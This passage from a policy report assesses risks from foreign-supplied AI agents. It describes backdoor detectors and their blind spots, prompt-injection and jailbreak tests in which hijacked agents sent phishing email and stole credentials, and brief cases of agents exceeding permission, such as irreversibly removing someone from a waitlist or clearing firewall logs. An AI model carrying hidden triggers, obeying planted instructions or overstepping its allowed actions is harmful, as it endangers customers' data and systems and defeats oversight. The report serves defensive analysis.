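Several groups have nevertheless built detectors that find most of the backdoors in their own tests. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe Microsoft's scanner, which relies on backdoored models' tendency to reproduce fragments of the data used to plant the backdoor. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, gave a language model a one-page summary of how an update had changed a trusted model and a note on what the update was supposed to do. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a statistical comparison with clean models. The error rates below for Microsoft's scanner come from *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

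| Detector | Backdoored models found | Clean models wrongly flagged | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | 36 of 41 (88%) | 0 of 13 | Works best when the trigger always produces the same output |
| Bulut | 40 of 47 (85%) | 7 of 320 (2.2%) | Found none of 12 backdoors that changed one character of a web address |
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | All | 2 of 6, then 0 of 6 after a correction | The false alarms came from clean models trained with a different setting |

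These results are better than one might expect from the theory, but the tests were small and fairly easy. Finding no false alarms among 13 clean models is consistent with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 20 percent. The tests of Microsoft's scanner used models of up to 14 billion parameters, while DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion. Bulut worked mainly with a model of 270 million parameters.

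The success rates also depend heavily on the form the backdoor takes. Bulut's main test used updates that changed all the weights in the model's main layers. When the same backdoor arrived in a small add-on to the weights, a common and cheap way to customize a model, the method found none of the 48 backdoored add-ons. A simpler check that ran the model on six example tasks found 41. Bulut did not test an attacker who knew the method, but an intelligence service would surely study published detectors before choosing a backdoor.

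In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) set a harder test. They released about 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion parameters, and assumed that the defender knows what kind of misbehavior to fear but has no training data and no clean copy for comparison. No method reliably exposed every backdoor. Three automated searches for the trigger never found it. Trying candidates one by one worked wherever the backdoor was effective, but the researchers had put the real trigger on the list of about 24,000 candidates, and a real defender would have to think of it first. Some models had no trigger phrase and turned negative whenever a certain person came up.

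A detector can help an investigator narrow the search for a backdoor's trigger even if it doesn't find the exact one. On a public test model that responds to a marker containing the word "deployment", the method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) ranked similar phrases first, although none of them set off the backdoor.

Removing a backdoor without first finding it is less reliable. Researchers at Anthropic showed in 2024 that standard safety training left hidden behaviors in place, and Bullwinkel and colleagues note that one kind of training made those behaviors harder to detect. More specialized methods have since done better on the models their developers tested them on.

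### The US government's tests of Chinese models

Most public evidence about Chinese models comes from tests of ordinary behavior, not searches for backdoors. In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in the material they were given. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When the testers used a common jailbreak (a way of phrasing a request to get around a model's refusals), the same DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models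 did.

The tests showed that an agent built on the DeepSeek models was easier for a stranger to hijack, which is a good reason not to give it a hospital's passwords. The commerce secretary said the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted", but none of the key findings concerned a hidden trigger or an instruction from the Chinese government.

The result also does not hold for Chinese models in general. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) reported that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks it tested succeeded against GLM-5.2, a model from a Beijing company. The testers chose the best of 31 attacks for each combination of four malicious tasks and three routes (email, calendar entries and documents). When they used an automated system to develop new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed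 American ones. CAISI published these results even though they favor a Chinese developer, which is some reason to trust its less favorable ones.

American models are also vulnerable to hijacking. NIST reported on a competition in which people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and at least one attempt succeeded against each model.

CAISI's evaluations vary in what they cover. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, the model's answers agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese but only 7 percent in English, so a test in English alone would have missed most of the bias. CAISI's 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro measured ability and cost, and placed the model about eight months behind the leading American models. A customer who hears that the government has "evaluated" a model should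 therefore ask what the evaluation covered.

CAISI downloaded the weights for GLM-5.2 and the DeepSeek model it compared, ran them on its own servers, and warned that the developers' own services might behave differently. Its security results are therefore most useful to organizations that also run downloaded weights on their own servers. They provide little information about a service like Kimi Claw, for which IAPS wanted the government to examine data flows and infrastructure as well.

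### CrowdStrike's test of politically sensitive prompts

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (November 2025) addressed the fear of sabotage more directly. It tested whether irrelevant political details changed the security of code written by DeepSeek's R1. The researchers combined 50 coding tasks with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as a financial institution based in Taiwan, and sent each combination five times, for 30,250 requests per model. Another AI model scored the code. It identified vulnerable code correctly 91 percent of the time in a sample of 85 answers that a person also scored.

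R1 wrote vulnerable code 27.2 percent of the time when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet, compared with 19 percent when the prompt had no such description. CrowdStrike called this an increase of almost 50 percent, which is roughly right in relative terms but amounts to about eight more flawed answers per hundred. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also made the code less secure. R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong 45 percent of the time, sometimes after planning the whole task.

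The Tibet figure alone is fairly weak evidence. R1 gave 250 answers for each description (50 tasks, five times each), so 27.2 percent is 68 answers, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. If the description made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance about 3 percent of the time, and the researchers tried 121 descriptions. The pattern across descriptions is more convincing, because the subjects that stood out were ones the Chinese authorities censor.

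CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code, although VentureBeat wrote that the company was "weaponizing" Chinese regulation. CrowdStrike suggested that political training had taught the model to associate certain groups with bad things, and that this had affected the code it wrote. But it said it lacked the information to determine the cause.

### Weak security, political bias and sabotage

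The tests of DeepSeek's models found weak security and political bias, but neither amounts to sabotage, which requires someone to have planted a harmful behavior on purpose. A model has weak security if any outsider can easily misdirect it. It is politically biased if it treats some subjects or people worse, which may simply reflect censorship rules that the developer follows openly.

A customer can measure the first two by running enough tests. Intent is much harder to establish from the product, because a deliberate flaw can look exactly like an accidental one. The best clues would be a narrow trigger, a consistent effect and an obvious beneficiary. If a model wrote sound code for everyone except one named hospital, and always made the same mistake in that hospital's password check, the pattern would be hard to explain as bias. A somewhat higher rate of assorted errors in code for Tibetan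 customers would be much less useful to an attacker, who could not predict which flaw would appear or whether a programmer would catch it.

The customer may have good reason to reject the product in all three cases, because worse code harms a Uyghur charity whatever the cause. But the remedies differ. A developer can fix weak security, and a customer can test for bias on the subjects that matter to it. Evidence of sabotage would be a reason to stop trusting the developer altogether.

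### What a clean result is worth

A customer can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a test result should change their estimate of the risk. Suppose they think there is a 2 percent chance that a model contains a backdoor, and a detector finds 60 percent of backdoors and never flags a clean model. Out of 10,000 such models, 200 would have a backdoor, and the detector would miss 80 of them. It would also pass all 9,800 clean models, so a model that passes has an 80 in 9,880 chance of containing a backdoor, or about 0.8 percent.

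The clean result cuts the estimated risk by more than half, which makes the test worthwhile. But this reduction depends on the 60 percent detection rate applying to the backdoors the customer is worried about. If an intelligence service chose a kind of backdoor that the detector finds only 10 percent of the time, a clean result would lower the estimate only from 2 percent to 1.8 percent. Running the same detector again would hardly help, because it would probably miss the same backdoors. A second detector that works differently could help more.

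The detector could also raise false alarms. If it flagged 2 percent of clean models, it would flag 196 of them along with the 120 backdoored ones. A flagged model would then have a 38 percent chance of containing a backdoor. That would justify keeping it away from patient records while someone investigates, but not accusing its developer.

### Tomorrow's version

The 0.8 percent applies only to the version the customer tested, and a state can order a change the following week. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that the developer carries out a harmful order, and the customer installs every update without further tests. After three years, the chance that the customer has received a backdoor is about 3.8 percent, compared with about 4.9 percent without the original test. The test still helps, but most of the remaining risk comes from versions released after it.

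In 2019 Britain's HCSEC Oversight Board warned that Huawei's future products would be difficult to manage until the company fixed its engineering. In May 2020 the United States tightened its sanctions, cutting Huawei off from many of the chips and design tools it relied on. The National Cyber Security Centre concluded that it could not vouch for equipment built with untested replacements, and in July the British government told operators to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. The government based this decision largely on what Huawei's future equipment would contain, which no inspection of its existing equipment could have shown.

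How long a clean test result for an AI agent stays useful depends on who controls the updates. Detectors that read a model's weights can't examine a hosted model unless the supplier provides them, and even then a clean result lapses as soon as the supplier changes the model. A hospital that runs downloaded weights can keep the file it tested indefinitely, but it then has to either do without improvements or test each new version before installing it. In both cases, it still has to check updates to the harness.

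## Which safeguards reduce the risk

A test result applies only to the version tested, so a hospital that wants to keep using an agent through updates also has to limit what a harmful update could do. Some safeguards are promises from the supplier, such as a commitment to store customers' data in Switzerland. Others are limits that the customer sets on its own systems, such as a firewall rule that stops an agent from contacting outside servers. A government that can compel the supplier can order it, perhaps in secret, to break its promises, but can't order a German hospital to change its firewall.

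### Kaspersky's Global Transparency Initiative

Kaspersky relied on promises that outsiders could partly check. It launched its Global Transparency Initiative in 2017, as American agencies were removing its software. Meyer (2018) reported that the company planned to move its "assembly line", which turns source code into finished products, by the end of 2018 and its data processing by the end of 2019. Moving the data of customers in Europe, the United States and Canada to Switzerland took three years, according to Computer Weekly's *Kaspersky shuts down data-processing activities in Russia*.

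Kaspersky lets visitors to its transparency centers review source code, detection rules and finished builds. It publishes a report twice a year on law enforcement requests and pays up to $100,000 for reports of flaws in its products. It also had an accounting firm audit how it develops and releases its detection rules. TÜV AUSTRIA, a certification body, examined the systems that process threat data and statistics.

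Moving the data helped protect it from interception. The 2017 directive was based partly on Russia's power to intercept traffic on Russian networks, which files sent from Ohio to Zurich need not cross. The audits make it harder for one dishonest employee to add a malicious detection rule without colleagues noticing. They help less against an order to the managers, who could tell everyone involved to cooperate. An audit also covers only a past period. A report that counts official requests would presumably omit any that the company had to keep secret.

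However, Kaspersky lists Moscow alongside Zurich, Frankfurt and Toronto among the data centers that its information security certificate covers. The company evidently still ran part of the same operation in Moscow, though this doesn't show that American customers' files went there.

### Why the Department of Commerce rejected the remedies

In January 2024, Kaspersky offered the Department of Commerce further measures. Their detailed terms are confidential, but the department published its main objections.

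One of the department's objections was that employees in Russia would keep "logical access", meaning they could still log in to the relevant systems remotely. This objection is sound, because the FSB can give those employees orders wherever the servers are. In principle, Kaspersky could have given people outside Russia sole control of the servers and the keys that approve updates. But its engineers in Russia would still have written much of the code, and the department also worried that they could deliberately build flaws into it.

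The department also objected that Kaspersky's leaders could change the company's data policies whenever they liked. That is true of every company's internal policies, so the objection matters only because Russia can compel Kaspersky. A supplier can make a promise harder to break by signing a contract with penalties or letting an outside company hold the keys. TikTok had offered American officials a similar arrangement, in which the American company Oracle would store Americans' data and inspect the app's source code. The government found that insufficient too, so a stronger offer from Kaspersky might also have failed.

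The final objection, also sound, is that nothing Kaspersky proposed would have stopped it from withholding updates, since reviewers can inspect only the updates it sends. But a supplier can make withholding easier to detect by publishing a fingerprint of every update, so that each customer can check whether it received the same files as everyone else. A bank would then quickly notice if it stopped getting new malware signatures or received one that nobody else had.

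Published fingerprints would not stop a supplier from telling hackers which customers run outdated software. This misuse is probably the hardest to prevent, and a customer can reduce the risk only by limiting what the supplier learns.

The objections show that some risk would have remained under Kaspersky's proposals, but not how much.

### Moving antivirus software out of the Windows kernel

Microsoft controls Windows, so it can limit what security companies' software can do without relying on their promises. It began its redesign after the CrowdStrike outage. Geller, a reporter at Cybersecurity Dive, describes the aim as protecting computers from the "disruptive effects of defective third-party software" in the kernel. Any protection against a supplier compelled by a state is therefore a side effect.

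Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) described a private preview of the user-mode interfaces that the company released in November 2026. The first release covers files, running programs, the registry (the database where Windows keeps its settings) and the Object Manager, which tracks resources that programs share. Windows can also recover if a protection rule causes problems at startup.

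Microsoft lists eight suppliers that plan to use the new interfaces, and Kaspersky is not among them. ESET plans to adopt them in February 2027, and SentinelOne, Trellix and TrendAI in the first half of that year. Microsoft's Defender will have only a preview in early 2027.

Without a kernel driver, a product could no longer alter the kernel's memory or hide there, so other software would be more likely to catch it tampering with the machine. The supplier could still misuse the product in other ways. Customers would also depend more on Microsoft, a US company, which is a bigger drawback for a Chinese ministry than for an American agency.

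In this design, Windows runs the privileged code itself and offers the security product a fixed list of operations. A company can limit an agent in the same way, by giving it a tool that can only move files into a holding folder, rather than a command line that can do anything.

### Limits a customer can set on an agent

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance that CISA and its partner agencies issued in May 2026, advises organizations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never to give them broad access. Many organizations already use agents for more than that, and the hospital that lets one maintain its patient records software is well outside the advice. The further an organization departs from the advice, the more it needs other limits.

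**Running an open-weight model in-house** removes the outside host, which is the supplier that could do the most harm. The customer still depends on the suppliers of the harness and the weights, and may only be replacing one foreign supplier with another, because some of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. In early 2026, IAPS counted Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, among the most capable open-weight models.

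**Fixing the version** means keeping the same weights and harness until the customer decides to change them. The customer records a fingerprint of each file and refuses to run anything that doesn't match. A state can then no longer reach the customer's systems through an update the customer hasn't approved. Some suppliers of hosted models let customers request a version by name, but customers have to take the supplier's word that they are getting it.

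**Blocking outbound connections** works best when the agent can reach only a short list of permitted addresses. If a hidden behavior or an instruction planted by a stranger makes the agent copy patient records, it can't send them anywhere else. Data can still leak through a permitted route, since an agent that is allowed to send email can attach a file. This limit does little against the supplier of a hosted model, because the model can't work without a connection to the supplier.

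**Narrow, short-lived credentials** limit what an agent can reach. The agencies give the example of a purchasing agent with broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over one minor tool connected to the agent inherits all of that access and can change contracts and approve payments. The agencies recommend giving each agent its own identity, limiting its rights to only the resources and time a job needs, and checking those rights at every request instead of once at startup. The hospital's agent might be able to propose changes to the records software but not open the live patient database.

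**Human approval** matters most for actions that nobody can undo. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant in Australia that booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's approval, and could not reverse the removal. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want a person to approve steps such as deleting critical records, resetting systems and sending data out of the network, and they want the organization, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. But people who approve hundreds of requests a day stop reading them, so it is better to make actions reversible where possible and require approval only for the few that are not.

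**Independent logs** are stored where the agent can't alter them. In another of the agencies' examples, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent has the rights to do both, so it does. The session file that Claude Code keeps on the user's machine is convenient, but an agent with that user's rights could presumably edit it. The file server's own log is better evidence if it is copied immediately to a separate machine.

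**A tested replacement model** is the main protection against losing service. When Anthropic withdrew its two best models in June 2026, customers who had already tested their tasks on another model could switch with less disruption. Ideally, the replacement's developer should be under a different government's jurisdiction, because one export order could cover several American developers. A company can use a hosted model every day and keep downloaded weights in reserve.

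| Safeguard | Copying data out | Altering systems | Revealing weaknesses | Withholding service | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model run in-house | Host receives nothing | Host can't change the instructions | Host learns nothing | Nobody can recall the weights | Behavior trained into the weights; the harness and add-ons |
| Fixed version | Keeps out harmful updates | Keeps out harmful updates | Keeps out harmful updates | Supplier can't disable files the customer holds | Anything already in that version, including flaws that updates would fix |
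| Blocked outbound connections | Strong if the model runs in-house | No direct effect | Strong if the model runs in-house | None | Permitted routes, such as email |
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | Limits what the agent can read | Limits what it can change | Limits what it can learn | None | Misuse within the permitted task |
| Human approval | Helps if sending data needs approval | Stops changes that a reviewer recognizes as harmful | Helps if sending data needs approval | None | Tired reviewers; harmful changes that look normal |
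| Independent logs | Detection afterwards | Detection afterwards, and help with repairs | Some detection | None | Damage already done; logs that nobody reads |
| Tested replacement | None | Lets work continue after the customer shuts the agent down | None | Strong | Lower quality; one government may control both suppliers |

The limits on credentials, approvals and connections work regardless of why an agent misbehaves. If the agent's account can't delete a file, the file is protected whether the cause is a compelled developer, an instruction a stranger planted in something the agent reads, or the agent's own mistake. This is a large advantage over investigating the developer, because the customer may never find out which of these caused the problem.

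### Official guidance in the United States

CAISI first asked for public advice on agent security, as ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026) reported in January. On February 17 it launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* divides the initiative into industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agents' security and identity. The identity research bears most directly on privileged access, because a company can't give an agent narrow rights if its systems can't tell the agent from the employee who started it.

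NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) will produce voluntary guidelines. Its stated aims are to help people adopt agents with confidence and to secure American dominance in the technology, so its plans don't address developers under orders from a foreign government. IAPS called the initiative a welcome step but recommended separate measures for Kimi Claw.

More specific documents followed in the autumn. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), which NIST published on October 27, is part of a series on how agents identify themselves and obtain permission. On November 9, NIST (2026) released a draft classification of attacks on agent systems and ways to mitigate them, open for comment until December 18. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) is mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. By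 then CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

The joint guidance of May 2026 is still the most practical of these for a customer. It refers buyers to CISA's 2025 minimum requirements for a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components and would help the hospital find out who made its agent. But the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organizations to take components from "trusted sources" without explaining how to judge a supplier that a state could compel.

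### The file server with and without restrictions

Suppose a company gives full administrator rights to an agent that tidies its file server, and the agent runs on a model hosted abroad. The host's government orders the host to obtain the finance folder and destroy one contract. The host adds an instruction for the model to compare every finance document for duplicates, so the host receives the documents during normal work. The agent then deletes the contract along with four thousand real duplicates. With administrator rights, it could also delete any backups stored on the server and clear the log. The host learns from the output of the agent's commands which security updates the server lacks. If the government later wanted to cause disruption, the host could stop the service halfway through the job.

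The company could instead run an open-weight model on a machine with no route to the internet. The agent gets its own account, which expires at the end of the day. It can read the files and move them to an archive or a holding folder, but can't delete anything. After 30 days, an administrator deletes whatever is in the holding folder. The server copies its log to a separate machine.

The host is gone, so nobody can order it to copy the folder or stop the service. A behavior hidden in the model's weights could still make the agent move the contract into the holding folder and list it as a duplicate. If the administrator checked 200 of the 4,000 files at random, the chance of finding it would be only 5 percent. A short ordinary program can check that every file in the holding folder has an identical copy outside it. The contract would fail this check because it has no copy. The program has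 to look outside the folder because two copies inside it could each appear to justify deleting the other.

This check works because "delete only exact duplicates" is a rule that a program can test. No similar program can confirm that the hospital's new login code is secure, so the remaining risk is much greater, and someone who understands the code has to review it before it goes into use.

If the company could make only one of the two changes, the choice would depend on whether it was more worried about disclosure or damage. Moving the model in-house would stop the host from receiving the finance folder, but an agent with administrator rights could still wreck the server. Restricting the agent's rights would protect the files from deletion, but a foreign host would still receive every document the agent read.

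### What the restrictions cost

The restricted agent is less useful. It can't email a file's owner to ask whether a draft still matters, look up how long the law requires the company to keep invoices, or repair a folder with the wrong permissions. An administrator now has to do each of these. The company also pays for 30 days of extra storage and for someone to maintain the system. The company might not need an agent at all for a job this simple, and the joint guidance recommends considering other solutions for repetitive tasks.

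Running a large model in-house takes far more memory than an office computer has. At one byte per parameter, the weights of DeepSeek's R1 fill about 671 gigabytes. A smaller model needs less memory but makes more mistakes. Even the large open-weight models have been somewhat behind the best hosted ones. IAPS thought Kimi K2.5 trailed by a relatively small margin in early 2026, and CAISI later found that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged too. A company that keeps using the same version falls further behind each month.

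Missing security updates is a more serious drawback of keeping a harness at one version. IAPS describes a flaw in OpenClaw that let attackers use a single malicious link to take over an agent on a user's machine and run any command. A company that had kept its harness at a vulnerable version would still have had that flaw. Most companies are more likely to be harmed by strangers exploiting a published flaw than by a state order. The joint guidance recommends keeping components up to date while being able to return to an earlier working version.

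The weights and the harness need different update schedules. Weights can stay fixed for months if the agent can't reach the internet. Harness fixes should usually spend a day or two on a test machine first, or less if attackers are already using the flaw. Even a two-hour delay in installing each CrowdStrike rule file would have spared a customer the July 2024 outage, because the company had withdrawn the faulty file by then. But waiting works because other customers run into the problem first. If a supplier sends a doctored update to only one hospital, waiting won't help unless the hospital can compare its file with the one everybody else received.

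## How an organization can weigh the risks

The German hospital can find out who makes and runs its agent, which governments could give those companies orders, and what testing and restrictions are likely to catch. It then has to weigh these facts together. Managers who consider only the developer's country may reject a foreign model that would be fairly safe on a restricted machine, while relying on test results alone may lead them to accept a hosted service that the supplier can change the next day.

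A rough calculation puts the options on one scale:

**expected yearly loss = chance that a state seeks this customer's access in a given year × chance that it orders the developer to help and the developer complies × chance that the safeguards fail × harm**

Each chance is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. The figure for the developer, for instance, is the chance that a state that wants this hospital's records issues an order and the developer complies. The appeals court in Kaspersky's case weighed probability against harm in much the same way, though without numbers.

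### What goes into each figure

The chance that a state seeks this access depends mostly on the customer. The hospital should ask what it holds that an intelligence service would want, whether the state has attacked similar organizations, and how good the state's relations with Germany are. A hospital that treats soldiers from a nearby base is at greater risk. The developer's location matters here only because it determines which states the hospital should ask about.

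To estimate the chance that a state will order the supplier to act and that the supplier will comply, the hospital needs to know where the supplier's engineers work, what local law lets officials demand, and what happened to companies that refused. It should make the same estimate for every company with real power over the agent, starting with the host. The formula leaves out the risks from recruited employees and intercepted connections, so a hospital worried about those has to estimate them separately and add the results.

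The hospital can estimate the chance that safeguards fail using technical evidence, including tests of the model, control over updates, and the limits it sets on what the agent can reach. A test that finds no backdoor lowers the estimate only to the extent that it could have detected the kind a state would choose. The supplier's promises count for very little here, because the estimate assumes that the supplier is already obeying a state.

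To estimate the harm, the hospital can use its own records of what a day without its systems costs, then add the cost of restoring data, compensating patients and paying fines. Injuries to patients are much harder to express in dollars. It helps to do the whole calculation separately for each of the four misuses, because a safeguard may work against one but not another.

Each piece of evidence should change only the estimate it bears on. A harsh intelligence law makes the developer more likely to comply with a state's demand, but it doesn't make the state more interested in a German hospital, so raising both estimates because of the law counts it twice.

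### Three options for the hospital

Every number in this example is invented. Suppose a successful attack would cost a hospital $50 million, and there is a 2 percent chance each year that a foreign state will seek access to the hospital's systems. The hospital could use an agent hosted by a foreign company. It could run the same model on its own restricted machines, which costs $150,000 a year. Or it could pay a domestic host $200,000 a year more than the foreign company charges.

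| Option | Combined chance | Expected loss | Extra cost | Total per year | Total if the foreign state's interest is 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign-hosted agent | 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.8 | $400,000 | None | $400,000 | $40,000 |
| Same model, self-hosted and restricted | 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.1 | $50,000 | $150,000 | $200,000 | $155,000 |
| Domestic host | 0.002 × 0.5 × 0.8 | $40,000 | $200,000 | $240,000 | $240,000 |

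Self-hosting has the lowest risk at first because the restrictions cut the chance that safeguards fail from 0.8 to 0.1. The domestic host's safeguards are no better than the foreign host's, and the example assumes it is just as likely to obey an order. It is safer than the foreign host only because the hospital's own government is less likely to want the records.

In the last column, the foreign state's interest falls to 0.002, the same as the domestic government's. The foreign-hosted agent then goes from the most expensive option to the cheapest by a wide margin, although its developer, its home country's laws and the product are unchanged. A review of the supplier alone would have missed the foreign state's level of interest, which decides the result here.

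The example probably overstates the risk of the self-hosted model. A state would have had to order any hidden behavior before the model's release, perhaps before it took any interest in the hospital, so the 0.5 should be lower. Lowering it would reduce the total by at most $50,000, since most of the cost is running the machines.

An average also doesn't show how losses are spread over time. With the foreign host, the hospital has a 0.8 percent chance each year (about once in 125 years) of losing $50 million, and otherwise loses nothing. An insurer covering thousands of hospitals could treat that risk as a loss of $400,000 a year for each one. But a single hospital that would have to close after such a loss has good reason to pay more than that to avoid the risk.

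### A defense contractor and a small design firm

Suppose a contractor that designs missile parts is considering the same foreign-hosted agent. The host's government would very much like the designs, so the contractor puts the chance of interest at 0.2 and the harm at $500 million. Its expected loss is $40 million a year. Running the model under restrictions on its own machines would cut that to $5 million, still far more than the $600,000 a domestic host would cost, including $200,000 in higher fees. No plausible price advantage would make the foreign host worthwhile. A good domestic model on the contractor's own machines might be better still.

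An American contractor may not be free to choose whether to use a product. According to Morgan Lewis, federal contractors must check a government website at least every three months for new exclusion orders under the 2018 supply-chain law. If an order might affect them, they must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether they have used the excluded product in government work, and report any use within three business days.

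By contrast, a four-person firm that designs restaurant menus might put the chance that a foreign state singles it out at 1 in 10,000 and the harm at $200,000. With the same foreign host, its expected loss is $8 a year. Almost any precaution against a compelled developer would cost more than that, so the firm should spend its money on backups and protection from ordinary criminals. The answer changes if the firm starts drawing floor plans for the missile company, because it then holds something the state wants and is probably easier to break into than its client.

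### Harm across many customers

The design firm's expected loss of $8 is based on a 1 in 10,000 chance that a state would single it out. A state might instead want to disrupt every customer of a popular agent on the same morning, which it could do with a single order to the host. If the chance that a state wants to do this is 1 percent a year (again an invented figure), each small firm's expected loss rises to $800.

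A careful firm would count its own expected loss of $800 a year, but it has much less reason to count what its failure costs other people. If each firm's outage also costs its clients and suppliers $300,000, the total expected loss per firm is $2,000 a year. If a safer agent costs $1,200 more a year, it makes sense for each firm to keep the risky one, since switching would save the firm at most $800. A government that adds up everyone's losses would still have good reason to forbid the risky agent, because switching all 100,000 firms would cost $120 million a year and prevent up to $200 million in expected harm.

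The CrowdStrike outage caused this kind of shared harm by accident. Many of the people it stranded at airports had never been CrowdStrike customers. Simultaneous failures are also slower to repair, because every victim needs the same technicians at once.

Governments have a further reason to step in. In the final text of its supply-chain rule, in the Federal Register (2024), the Commerce Department argues that private companies often lack the "incentive, information, or resources" to look for malicious suppliers. The department can read intelligence that a design firm will never see. It banned Kaspersky's antivirus sales as a class, although Sidley's *U.S. Commerce Department Issues First-of-Its-Kind Determination* points out that many people had expected it to license individual deals.

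But the argument from shared harm has limits. If the safer agent cost $2,500 more a year, forbidding the risky one would do more harm than good. The argument is also much stronger for sabotage and withheld service than for copied files, since a state would gain little from copying 100,000 restaurant menus. And a government could sometimes get most of the benefit from a narrower rule, such as requiring suppliers to release updates in stages. The department doesn't rely only on the number of users. An earlier version of its rule covered some software only if at least a million people used it, but the final version dropped that threshold because a product with few users can also be dangerous.

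### What officials look at

American and European officials have drawn up their own lists of criteria. They don't use a formula, but most of the items on their lists fit one of this formula's four figures.

| Figure | Commerce Department rule | Federal Acquisition Security Council | NIST guidance | EU proposal of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State seeks access | What the foreign government has said and done; who the customers are | Threats to federal systems | Threats to the organization and their likelihood | Past cyberattacks attributed to the country |
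| Order and compliance | Foreign ownership, control and jurisdiction; local laws | Foreign ownership, control or influence | Foreign ownership, control or influence | Laws on access to data and early reporting of flaws; lack of legal remedies |
| Safeguards fail | Whether anyone can reduce the risk; independent audits | Whether the supplier or the government can reduce the risk | Security controls at the supplier and the customer | Vulnerabilities found in a coordinated assessment |
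| Harm | Severity for safety, infrastructure, data, the economy and more | Effects on government missions and critical functions | Impact on the organization | Importance of the asset to a critical sector |

The Commerce Department's rule is in force and explicitly covers artificial intelligence. It treats a company as a supplier even if it only operates, updates or services a product, which fits AI agents well. For connected software, officials may also consider whether outsiders can verify the safeguards. But officials don't have to consider any of the criteria, and the rule assigns no weights, so two officials could reach opposite conclusions from the same facts. The criteria also include existing exclusion orders, according to the regulation's text at CustomsMobile, so one agency's decision can become evidence for another, even if both relied on the same information.

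The rule applies only to suppliers with ties to governments that the department calls foreign adversaries, such as China and Russia, so it can't help anyone judge an order from Washington or London. It also treats any citizen of an adversary country as having such ties, wherever they live and whether or not that country's government has any power over them, unless they are an American citizen or permanent resident.

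The department used its powers again on December 1, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Notice of Final Determination* (2026) barred RETN, a company that carries internet traffic, from serving Americans after January 1, 2027. RETN had until December 2 to tell its customers, which left them about a month to find another supplier, while Kaspersky's customers had more than three months. The notice doesn't explain why RETN is dangerous, so customers can't use it to judge similar companies. In *How FCC Covered List Blitz Is Sidelining Commerce Dept*, the lawyer Peter Jeydel doubts that the office behind these bans has a clear future now that the Federal Communications Commission writes so many rules, but the RETN order suggests that the office is still active.

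The Federal Acquisition Security Council recommends exclusions from government purchases under a 2021 regulation. The factors it considers include a product's access to data and system privileges, the setting in which an agency uses it, and the credibility of the information against it. The last would be a good addition to any customer's list, though outsiders can't see how the council applied that factor to Acronis.

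**NIST's guidance on supply-chain risk**, published in 2022 and updated in 2024, is voluntary for private companies. It recommends that organizations start with their most critical systems, then rate the likelihood and impact of a failure. It is the closest of the four to the hospital's problem, and it doesn't name any countries.

The EU's proposed revision of its Cybersecurity Act has changed a good deal since the European Commission presented it on January 20, 2026. The original draft let the Commission designate whole countries as cybersecurity concerns. The law firm CMS lists among the criteria a country's laws on reporting vulnerabilities early, a lack of legal remedies, and hackers the state supports or tolerates. Another firm, Hogan Lovells, adds laws on access to data and past attacks attributed to the country. Companies controlled by a designated country would count as high-risk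 suppliers. They would lose access to EU funding and public contracts, and customers in critical sectors might have to remove their equipment, according to Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States’ Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026).

National governments wanted a clearer method for identifying high-risk suppliers, according to a May 22 progress report, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Several also asked the Council's lawyers whether the EU had chosen a proper legal basis. Jones Day connects this question to a recent opinion by an adviser to the EU's highest court, who thought that each country decides for itself how to protect its national security.

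Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026), citing a Politico report, says the governments gave up on designating countries at the end of November because they feared Chinese trade retaliation. Kitson's *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security* (2026) says regulators would concentrate on individual companies and keep the power to ban or remove dangerous equipment. They would still consider risks from outside the EU when they assess a sector, but without singling out a country. The proposal is not yet law. The change gives the hospital no reason to trust Chinese suppliers more, because by these accounts the governments were worried about trade and had learned nothing new about the suppliers' security.

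### Whether the figures are just guesses

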